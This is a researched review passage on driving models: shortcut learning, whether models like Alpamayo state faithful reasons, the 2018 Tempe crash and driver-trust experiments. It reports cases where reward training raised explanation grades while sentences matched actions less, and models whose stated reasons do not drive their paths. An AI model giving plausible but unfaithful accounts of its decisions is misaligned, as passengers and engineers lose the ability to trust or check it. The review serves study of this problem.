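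*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned planners on 100 pairs of short routes built in the CARLA driving simulator. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something unfamiliar. On average, the planners' success rate was 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes. The success rate of a program with hand-written rules, extended to handle the new situations and given exact information about the scene, fell by only 1.8%, which shows that the unfamiliar routes were passable.

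Some individual results were much worse than the average. The scores below are out of 100 and combine the success rate with a measure of driving quality.

| What changed | Planner | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks lost their cones but kept the large warning sign | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Roadworks lost the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| A group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |
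| A wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road on it | all four of the better planners | about 100 | 0 |

PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case of a shortcut. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain why it failed to avoid roadworks without cones. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might. A passenger who had seen it pass a hundred ordinary roadworks would have had no hint of either failure.

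The same group had already moved, added and removed objects in PlanT 2.0's input and found that the planner was sensitive to cones. In *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), they remark that it is easy to see where a planner fails but hard to understand why. Closed-loop tests don't remove that difficulty, because a planner can fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 269 turns at junctions. Four planners whose proposed paths succeeded on 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM completed only 9–68% in closed-loop simulators. Small errors in the car's heading caused much of the trouble. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made one planner fail 14 of 44 turns that it otherwise passed. Human drivers rarely get into such positions, so recordings of their driving give planners little practice at recovering. Training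 on recordings raised a lane-keeping program's completion rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and then letting it drive and correcting it in the situations it got into raised the rate to 76%.

The tests can also be faulty. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight planners. In HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, the version of DrivoR that couldn't see current traffic scored 32.2, close to the 36.4 it scored with cameras. Löwens and colleagues suggest this was because the scenarios came from only 12 routes, most of them straight. A closed-loop test can't expose a planner that ignores traffic unless the traffic requires the planner to respond.

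### What varied testing leaves undetected

A test can separate two cues only if the tester thinks to separate them. A scene with 30 cues that may each be present or absent has 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Testers can try far fewer if each cue affects the planner's decision independently. De Haan and colleagues made a similar assumption when they searched for the true causes in their simple control tasks, and they needed only tens of trial runs. But the assumption fails for a planner that slows only when it detects both the pedestrian and the building, and testers may never try the dangerous combination.

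Testing in a simulator can't reveal that a planner relies on a particular cue if the simulator's designers never varied that cue. CARLA normally has no animals in the road, so a planner can learn to stop for things shaped like its pedestrians. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the pedestrians with animals, two planners were more likely to respond properly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. Simulator tests also can't reveal a shortcut based on something the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a particular kind of glare in a real camera. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and accept that testing can never fully cover rare situations.

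Several groups are trying to stop planners from learning shortcuts. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a component during training that is meant to cancel misleading associations. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) withholds the car's speed from the part of the network that interprets the scene. Models that write out their reasons may also rely on shortcuts, since *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) finds it unclear whether their better driving comes from causal reasoning or from patterns in the language.

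All these methods involve training a new network, which may learn a shortcut the old one didn't have, so engineers would have to repeat their tests on it.

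## Driving models that state their reasons

A car whose behaviour does not reveal its reasons might be able to report them in words. A vision-language-action model is a driving model that takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path. As the car slows for a crossing, the model might write that a pedestrian is about to step out, and a passenger or an engineer could read this.

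A driving model's stated reason is a faithful explanation if it identifies what actually produced the decision, but it may only sound right. For example, a planner that slows for a brick building could learn to write that it is slowing for a pedestrian. If the two always appeared together, readers would not notice the error.

### From images to a sentence to a path

NVIDIA, a maker of computer chips, publishes a family of these models called Alpamayo for other companies to build on. Its paper on the original model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes three steps:

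1. A vision network converts images from the car's cameras into a form that a language model can process, alongside the car's recent motion.
2. The language model writes a sentence or two naming a manoeuvre and its cause, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which fix the car's position at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds.

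All this took 99 milliseconds on the computer NVIDIA used for timing, and writing the sentence took 70 of them.

The action expert has access to both the sentence and what the language model computed from the images and the car's motion. It can therefore follow the sentence, work directly from the images, or continue what the car was already doing. Nothing in the design ensures that the sentence decides the path, even though the sentence comes first. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA staff of 171 papers, says the core risk of models that describe a scene in words is that the text can look like reasoning even when a separate component produced the action.

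The table is based on NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an August overview, and its *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), which introduced the newest model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model | Introduced | Parameters | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, at first called Alpamayo-R1 | January 2026 | 10 billion | first open release |
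| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | newer language model, reinforcement learning, navigation instructions |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | May 2026 | 34 billion | cameras covering all directions |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | runs on the car's own computer, writes reasons only when needed |

NVIDIA intends the three larger models mainly for data centres, where developers can use them to train smaller models for cars. A small model that learns only to copy Alpamayo's paths may learn its own shortcuts, so Alpamayo's stated reasons would be poor evidence about why a car running the small model brakes. Alpamayo 2 Edge avoids this problem because it can write its own reasons in the car.

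NVIDIA makes strong claims for these sentences. It says on its developer page that they explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions, and in its overview that this lets people audit decisions for safety. In its introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super, it suggests using them to find out whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in producing the path. In a statement reported in Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, chief executive Jensen Huang speaks of cars that "explain decisions, earn trust".

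NVIDIA also has evidence that learning to write reasons improves driving. On difficult recorded scenes, it reduced the error of the model's paths by about 12%. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model drove off the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version that wrote no reasons. It came too close to another road user in 3% of cases instead of 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. (The August overview gives the reduction in close encounters as 35%, but in the paper that figure belongs to driving off the road.)

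Better driving doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. For instance, training a model to write about pedestrians might make it better at detecting them, even if the sentences didn't affect its choice of path. This caution comes from inside NVIDIA, where Pavone leads the autonomous vehicle research group.

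### Training for agreement

To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA collected 700,000 video segments with short explanations. People wrote some of the explanations, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote others. A human annotator first sees only the two seconds before the driver's decision and notes anything that might matter. The annotator then watches what the driver did next and explains it using only the causes already noted. This stops annotators from citing something the driver could not yet have seen.

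The procedure makes the explanations more plausible, but they are still an outsider's guesses about why a human driver acted, and they contain no information about what will determine the network's path. A model that imitates them learns to write what an annotator would write about the scene, which may not match how the model plans.

After this training, the sentence and the path often disagreed. At one stop sign, the model wrote that it would stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several sentences and paths for each scene, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score had three parts:

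- A large language model graded the sentence from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation.
- A program translated the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and checked them against the manoeuvre in the sentence. It gave 1 if both speed and steering matched, and otherwise 0.
- Another program assessed the path itself, including whether it would cause a collision.

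The paper reports the results for a small research version with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Grade of the sentence | Agreement of sentence and path | Average error of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for the sentence | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for the sentence and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus rewards for the sentence, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

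When NVIDIA rewarded its driving model only for the sentences giving its reasons, the grader rated those sentences much higher, but they matched the model's paths less often. Anyone who read the sentences without checking the paths would have thought the model's explanations had improved. NVIDIA solved that problem by also rewarding agreement between the sentences and the paths.

Agreement is still weaker than faithfulness. The sentence and the path can match simply because both depend on the images. The check also covers only the manoeuvre, so a model that writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian earns the point if it slows, even if it slowed for the building behind her.

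The released version of Alpamayo 1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the guide that accompanies the code. NVIDIA introduced this training with Alpamayo 1.5, as described in its *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026).

### Planning without images or reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training driving models on reasons matters by training some without them. They built about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a set of recorded real drives. Each sample contained camera images, the human driver's path, and text giving the car's speed, past positions and route. They gave GPT-4.1 the path and details of the scene, and had it explain in writing why the driver took that path.

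They then trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of this material missing. The test used 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The scores below are for three seconds of driving. In the simulator, other road users followed their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

| What the model received | Wrote reasons | Score on recordings | Score in the simulator | Collisions |
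|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and all the text | yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and all the text | no | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| All the text, no images | no | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and text without past positions | yes | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images only | yes | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

With only text about its own motion and route, one model planned as well as another that also saw the road and wrote reasons. Removing the text harmed planning far more than removing the images and the reasons together. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths did not change this pattern. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and that the planned path mostly extends the car's recent motion.

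The result may be due to the test as much as to the models, as when the planner VAD kept a low error with blank camera images. If a model rarely needs to see the road to plan three seconds of driving, reasons about what is on the road are unlikely to help.

Comparing separately trained models also can't show what any one of them does with its reasons. The model trained without reasons shows that good scores are possible without them, but the model trained with reasons might still use them.

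Song and colleagues came closer to answering this with experiments on finished models. In one, they mirrored the car's past positions from left to right but didn't change the images. The model still wrote correct reasons for, say, a left turn, while its path turned right. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected. In another experiment, they replaced the decision in the model's reasons with an incompatible one from another scene, and its score on recordings fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. But two quite different paths can earn similar scores, so the paths may still have changed.

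### Editing a finished model's reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the paths directly. They took four finished models (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5) and let each write its reasons for a scene. They then changed the text and had the same model produce a path from the same images and motion. Since only the text had changed, it must have caused any systematic difference in the path. This shows whether a particular model uses its reasons, which Song and colleagues could not learn by comparing models with different training. (Manalu and colleagues make the same criticism, though they overlook the experiment in which Song and colleagues swapped the decision.)

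A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. For each scene, Manalu and colleagues therefore also had the model plan from a paraphrase of its own text, and calculated

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the average distance between two paths at matching moments. Suppose that changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "carry on, the road is clear" moves the path by 0.9 metres, and that "halt for the person crossing" moves it by 0.3. The difference of 0.6 metres is the effect of the changed meaning. (These figures are invented.) A negative result means that the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

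They changed the decision by (1) having a language model rewrite it, for instance by turning a move to the left into a move to the right, (2) negating it with a template, or (3) replacing it with a decision from another scene. They also deleted the text altogether. The table gives the average Δ in metres, and the last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. DriveLM is a set of 799 scenes based on nuScenes, and NVIDIA's data contains 349 driving events.

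| Model and data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's data | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's data | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's data | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

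AutoVLA and ORION respond mostly to whether any text is present. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved their paths more than changing its meaning did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but its largest response was only 19% of its response to losing the cameras.

It is hard to tell how small an average shift of 0.64 metres is without knowing what the edits required. If a car travelling at 30 km/h brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, then after 6.4 seconds it is about 36 metres behind where it would have been without braking. The average distance between the two paths over that time is about 13 metres. If many of the edits were of this kind, an average shift of 0.64 metres would mean that the model mostly ignored the new text. But moving left instead of right within a lane changes a path by only a metre or so, and we can't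 tell from the average how many edits were that minor. The formula also measures only how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new text required.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded more strongly than Alpamayo 1. Either reinforcement learning or the new language model could have strengthened the link between text and path, because NVIDIA changed both between the two versions. Manalu and colleagues describe the models as differing only in the reinforcement learning.

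Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 have produced conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave it reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene and found no measurable effect on its path. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), VLADriveBench, a set of tests run in the CARLA simulator, found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's does not. The tests used different scenes and methods, and it remains unclear how much Alpamayo 1.5 relies on the reasons it states.

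### Erasing the object named as the reason

A driving model's stated reason can be true even if it has no influence on the car's path. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian, and this causes it both to brake and to write that it is braking for her. Editing the sentence would not change the braking, but the pedestrian is still the reason for it. To find out whether the sentence is true, engineers have to change the scene and see whether the car still brakes.

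Manalu and colleagues did this by erasing the object that a model had named as its reason. They marked the object in every camera image and used an image-editing program to fill in the background. The program also removed shadows and reflections that might have revealed the object, and five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average. The models then wrote new reasons and planned new paths in 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

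None of the new explanations referred to the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on the images, but the paths didn't always follow the new descriptions. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would move left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same.

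Manalu and colleagues judged these cases by inspection and do not report how often the path changed, which is the most important figure for assessing faithfulness. With 157 cases, a simple count would have estimated the share for Alpamayo 1.5 to within about 8 percentage points. The cases in which the path did not change would also need interpretation. If a car says it has stopped for a lorry at a red light, it may still have good reason to stop after the lorry is erased, and that would not make its stated reason false.

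They also checked whether the models' original paths went in the direction stated in the original text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, both slightly less than half.

The comparison is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the path ended on, but NVIDIA defines a "nudge" as a temporary move around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its line. A car that nudges left on a road curving right will end up on the right. NVIDIA's check follows the steering along the way, which may partly explain why it found much better agreement, although it also used a different version of the model.

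AutoVLA's path hardly depends on the content of its text, yet the text predicts the direction nine times out of ten. A passenger could rely on such text to learn what the car is about to do, which supports trust based on predictability, but she may not be able to rely on it to learn why.

### What explanations do to drivers and passengers

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) studied the effect of short spoken explanations on 64 people in a driving simulator. The car could brake by itself and played a message shortly before it did. "How" messages described the action, such as "The car is braking", while "why" messages gave the cause, such as "Obstacle ahead". People who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Those who heard only "why" messages drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

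The message "Obstacle ahead" describes the road, so it would help a driver even if the car were braking for another reason. The messages were also correct, because the researchers wrote them and placed the obstacles. To predict what the car will do next time, a passenger also needs to know that the obstacle made it brake.

Later experiments included wrong explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives and varied the accuracy of the explanations. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with its explanations. Errors also made people think less of its driving, although the driving was identical, and more serious errors had larger effects. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested 39 people in a simulator and found that passengers became more anxious when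 specific explanations revealed mistakes in the car's perception.

Whether people were right to think less of the driving depends on how the car produced its explanations. If a car uses the same perception to write its explanations and plan its path, one that describes a cyclist as a road sign may also steer as if the cyclist were one. If the explanations have no connection with the path, the mistake shows only that the car explains badly. Passengers can't tell which kind of car they are in, so they may lose trust in a car that drives well.

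They face the opposite danger when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. People in these experiments could notice errors because the explanations didn't fit what they saw, but an unfaithful explanation usually does fit, since the model writes it from the same images. For example, a passenger reads that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, looks up and sees one. Her trust rises, but it is what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted, because she has learned nothing about whether the car would slow for a pedestrian on another street.

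People's liking for explanations in terms of purpose may add to the effect. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) reviews research on drivers and warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence without changing the car's competence. NVIDIA's experiment with rewards suggests how a company could cause this unintentionally. When NVIDIA rewarded the model's sentences for quality alone, their grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 while their agreement with the path fell. If passengers judge explanations roughly as that grader did, they would have trusted the model more as its sentences became a worse guide to its driving.

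This risk is plausible but largely unmeasured, because Kaufman and colleagues varied whether explanations were accurate, not whether they were faithful. A better experiment would use two cars whose explanations are equally believable but faithful in only one, and ask passengers to predict what each car would do once the object named in its explanation was gone. If explanations help people calibrate their trust, passengers of the car with faithful explanations should predict more accurately.

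### Tightening the link

NVIDIA responds that training can make the sentence and the path agree, and its results partly support this. Adding the reward for agreement raised the score from 0.53 to 0.85 without lowering the quality of the sentences. Gammelli and Pavone report that their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, and by 18% over training only for accurate paths, while the model drove about as well. These are gains over other methods, so they don't show how often the explanations are right.

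Training can only improve what the reward measures. NVIDIA developed Alpamayo 2 Edge with AlpaJudge, a model that scores the quality of written reasoning in line with human judgments. Such scores help remove invented pedestrians from explanations, but neither a person nor a model that imitates human judgments can tell from an explanation alone what caused the driving model to choose its path. A stricter reward would erase the object named in the explanation from the images, run the driving model again and give a point only if the path changed as the explanation implied. This would require edited images and a second run for every scene, which may be practical for a sample of the training data.

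Checks can also run while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes a monitor that compares each sentence with the accompanying path. The monitor could catch a model that writes "left" and steers right, but not one that slows for a building and writes "pedestrian", because slowing also fits the stated reason.

Engineers can check an explanation by erasing the object it names from the model's input and seeing whether the decision changes, but passengers can't. Until a company has measured how often the stated causes are correct for the model in its cars, it could show passengers only what the car is about to do, such as "turning left", which they can check within a few seconds.

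## The 2018 Tempe crash and the supervision of automated cars

When nobody can tell from the driver's seat what a car's software is responding to, the usual safeguard is a person who watches the road and takes over if the car goes wrong. That safeguard failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report does not name Herzberg; her name comes from the broadcaster KPBS (2019).

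The car was a Volvo, and Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software did all the driving on mapped routes while an operator supervised it from the driver's seat.

### The last six seconds

The software tracked objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and assigned it a goal based on that class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted each object's path from its goal and earlier positions.

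This method worked badly for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers had not included such a crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals, so the software could predict it only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

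| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | not yet detected | none | operator looks down |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | car continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two | |
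| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | steering around her is no longer possible; one-second pause begins |
| about 1 | bicycle | in the car's lane | operator looks up |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | pause ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | bicycle | in the car's lane | operator turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

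The car first detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it erased the evidence that she was moving across the road.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within the limits that Uber had set for automatic braking. In an emergency, the software also held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no signal when this delay began. If the crash was still unavoidable after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

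The pause probably mattered less than the wrong predictions before it. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 70 km/h. Braking immediately at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. To stop in time, the car would have had to predict about a second earlier that she was crossing.

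The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

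The operator had a clear view of the road. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. But the operator's phone was in the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

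The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### What 73 trips could teach

The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. Although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, these trips had not exposed the gap in the software.

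One reason is that many people who cross a road wait for a gap in the traffic. A car drives past them whether it has correctly predicted their path or treats them as stationary, so the operator can't tell which it is doing. When a pedestrian did walk into the car's path, an attentive operator would have braked before she could see what the software would do. Engineers could have found out afterwards by replaying the recording without her intervention.

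The number of trips is also less reassuring than it seems. If a car failed on 4% of trips, the chance of 73 trips in a row without a failure would be

0.96^73 ≈ 0.05.

So 73 good trips are weak evidence against a failure rate of one in 25. By the same standard, 50,000 good trips would not rule out a rate of about one in 17,000. Both figures assume that trips are independent, and they count trips of every kind. Far fewer trips would have involved a pedestrian stepping into the car's path at night.

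Uber's engineers could have learned from the design, without any driving, that the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to anticipate such pedestrians, and it could have tested the software the same way. Lee and See would call this evidence about process, and here it would have been more useful than thousands of good trips.

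The operator may have wrongly learned from her trips that it was safe to look away from the road. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that night, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg, on the same stretch of road. Nothing happened, so she had no reason to think that looking away there was dangerous.

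The NTSB calls this automation complacency, meaning that a person monitors an automated system poorly, typically because it rarely fails. The recordings establish that the operator relied on the system, but nobody measured her trust in it, and she may have been bored rather than confident. Other operators relied on it too. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks of its in-car videos caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

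The NTSB has found inattention and overreliance in other crashes, including the 2016 Tesla death that Danks mentioned. It concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that the better a system works, the more likely they are to miss one. Crash investigations can't show how common this is, because they leave out the drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash.

### How trust changes with use

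Experiments can follow many drivers from their first minutes with a system. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany had 31 people play Tetris in a simulated car that drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. The participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through and stopped by itself at the roadside.

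In a second experiment with 47 people, the researchers told some participants in advance that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These participants also experienced such a stop during practice. The table shows average trust at five points. The group without a malfunction rated its trust at the same stages of the drive.

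| Group | Before the drive | Before the malfunction | Just after it | One manoeuvre later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction | 4.88 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without warning | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction after warning | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

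A malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and one more uneventful manoeuvre restored most or all of it. People who had been warned about possible malfunctions showed no significant drop. The warning did not lower their initial trust, and they finished with about as much trust as people who had not been warned. It kept their trust steady but did not necessarily make it more accurate. The groups were small, with 11 or 12 people in each of the last two rows.

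These ratings do not show whether trust was calibrated, because nobody compared them with the car's actual success rate. In each experiment, people who saw a malfunction without warning ended with about as much trust as those who saw none, and the small differences were not significant. That could be reasonable, because they had learned that a failing car stops safely. The Tempe car had no such protection against the failure that killed Herzberg, and its software did not detect that failure until too late.

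Trust falls when failures are frequent and the driver has to deal with them. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 72 people in a simulator and analysed the data from 50. In each of four short drives, the car began following the vehicle ahead too closely, with a visual warning in only two of the drives. People trusted automated driving less afterwards, and whether they got a warning affected their trust after each drive more than the amount of traffic did. They experienced four failures in about 20 minutes, which gave them much more opportunity to learn than an owner whose car fails once a year.

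*Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust rose during simulator sessions and had dropped four months later, though it was still higher than before the first session. People may have reconsidered what they had seen, or the experience may simply have faded. A fall in average trust is evidence of better calibration only if it occurs in the situations that the car handles badly.

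Trust ratings are also a poor guide to whether anyone is watching the road. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle* (2025), participants completed 16 simulator trials. More reliable automation raised their trust but lowered their situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening around the car. This fits the NTSB's account of complacency. A higher success rate justifies more trust, but a supervisor who responds by watching less may be unable to help when the car fails.

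People seem to come to rely on automated cars quickly on real roads. *Do you trust me?* describes a study in which people rode on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back seat controlled it. After a couple of hours, most did not intervene when the car swerved suddenly to avoid a hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they gave participants no trust questionnaire. Some people may have frozen, and others may have judged, correctly, that grabbing the wheel would make things worse.

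### Telling drivers about the limits

A briefing might remind drivers that an automated system can fail, even if experience teaches them to expect it to work. Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute tested this with 55 drivers who had never used a Level 2 car. Each heard a briefing of about five minutes. One version gave only the minimum found in a typical manual, another explained how the system senses the road and why bad weather impairs it, and a third emphasised the system's limits and the driver's duty to take over.

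After a short practice, everyone supervised the simulated car for 15 minutes on a motorway. The vehicle ahead then braked too hard for the automation to handle, and the system prompted the driver to take over. The trust ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Briefing | Trust at the start | After the briefing | After practice | After the emergency | Median time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 s |
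| How it works | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 2.1 s |
| Its limits | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 s |

Trust rose in every group, and the type of briefing did not significantly affect the increase. Even people who had just heard about the system's limits reported slightly more trust than before. The largest increase came with the practice drive, a short trip on a straight stretch of motorway with no emergencies, which gave people almost no information about how the car would handle hard braking.

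The briefings had a clearer effect on behaviour. Drivers who had learned how the system works looked longer at its displays, and took over faster than those who had learned its limits. They did not take over significantly faster than the group given the minimum briefing, so it is unclear whether the explanation made drivers faster or the emphasis on limits made them slower.

Drivers whose trust had risen most also reported more mind-wandering, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.30), so one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The experiment doesn't establish that attention fell as trust rose, because the researchers analysed eye movements in a single 24-second window and asked about mind-wandering only once, after the emergency.

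An American experiment on briefings had a different result. The AAA Foundation, a road-safety research organisation, recruited 90 drivers for *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. Half were told that their system was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The rest were told that the same system was called "DriveAssist" and received training that put more emphasis on its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident and more likely to need more than five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched itself off. Many of the differences in understanding and confidence persisted after people had driven the car, and some grew.

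The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The Japanese briefing on capabilities explained why the cameras might fail, while the American one promoted convenience and used a name that suggested autonomy. Drivers may respond faster after learning how a system works but more slowly after hearing how good it is, and a company that tells its customers about "capabilities" could be giving them either kind of information.

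In *Evidence review exploring human factors*, written for the UK Department for Transport, Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities in Level 2 cars. But ignorance of her role does not explain the Tempe operator's behavior. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge about operating the system as a factor in the crash.

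### Displays of the car's confidence

A briefing takes place before the drive, but the car's chance of success changes from one junction to the next. Displaying the system's confidence could help the driver track those changes, provided that its confidence falls where its performance does.

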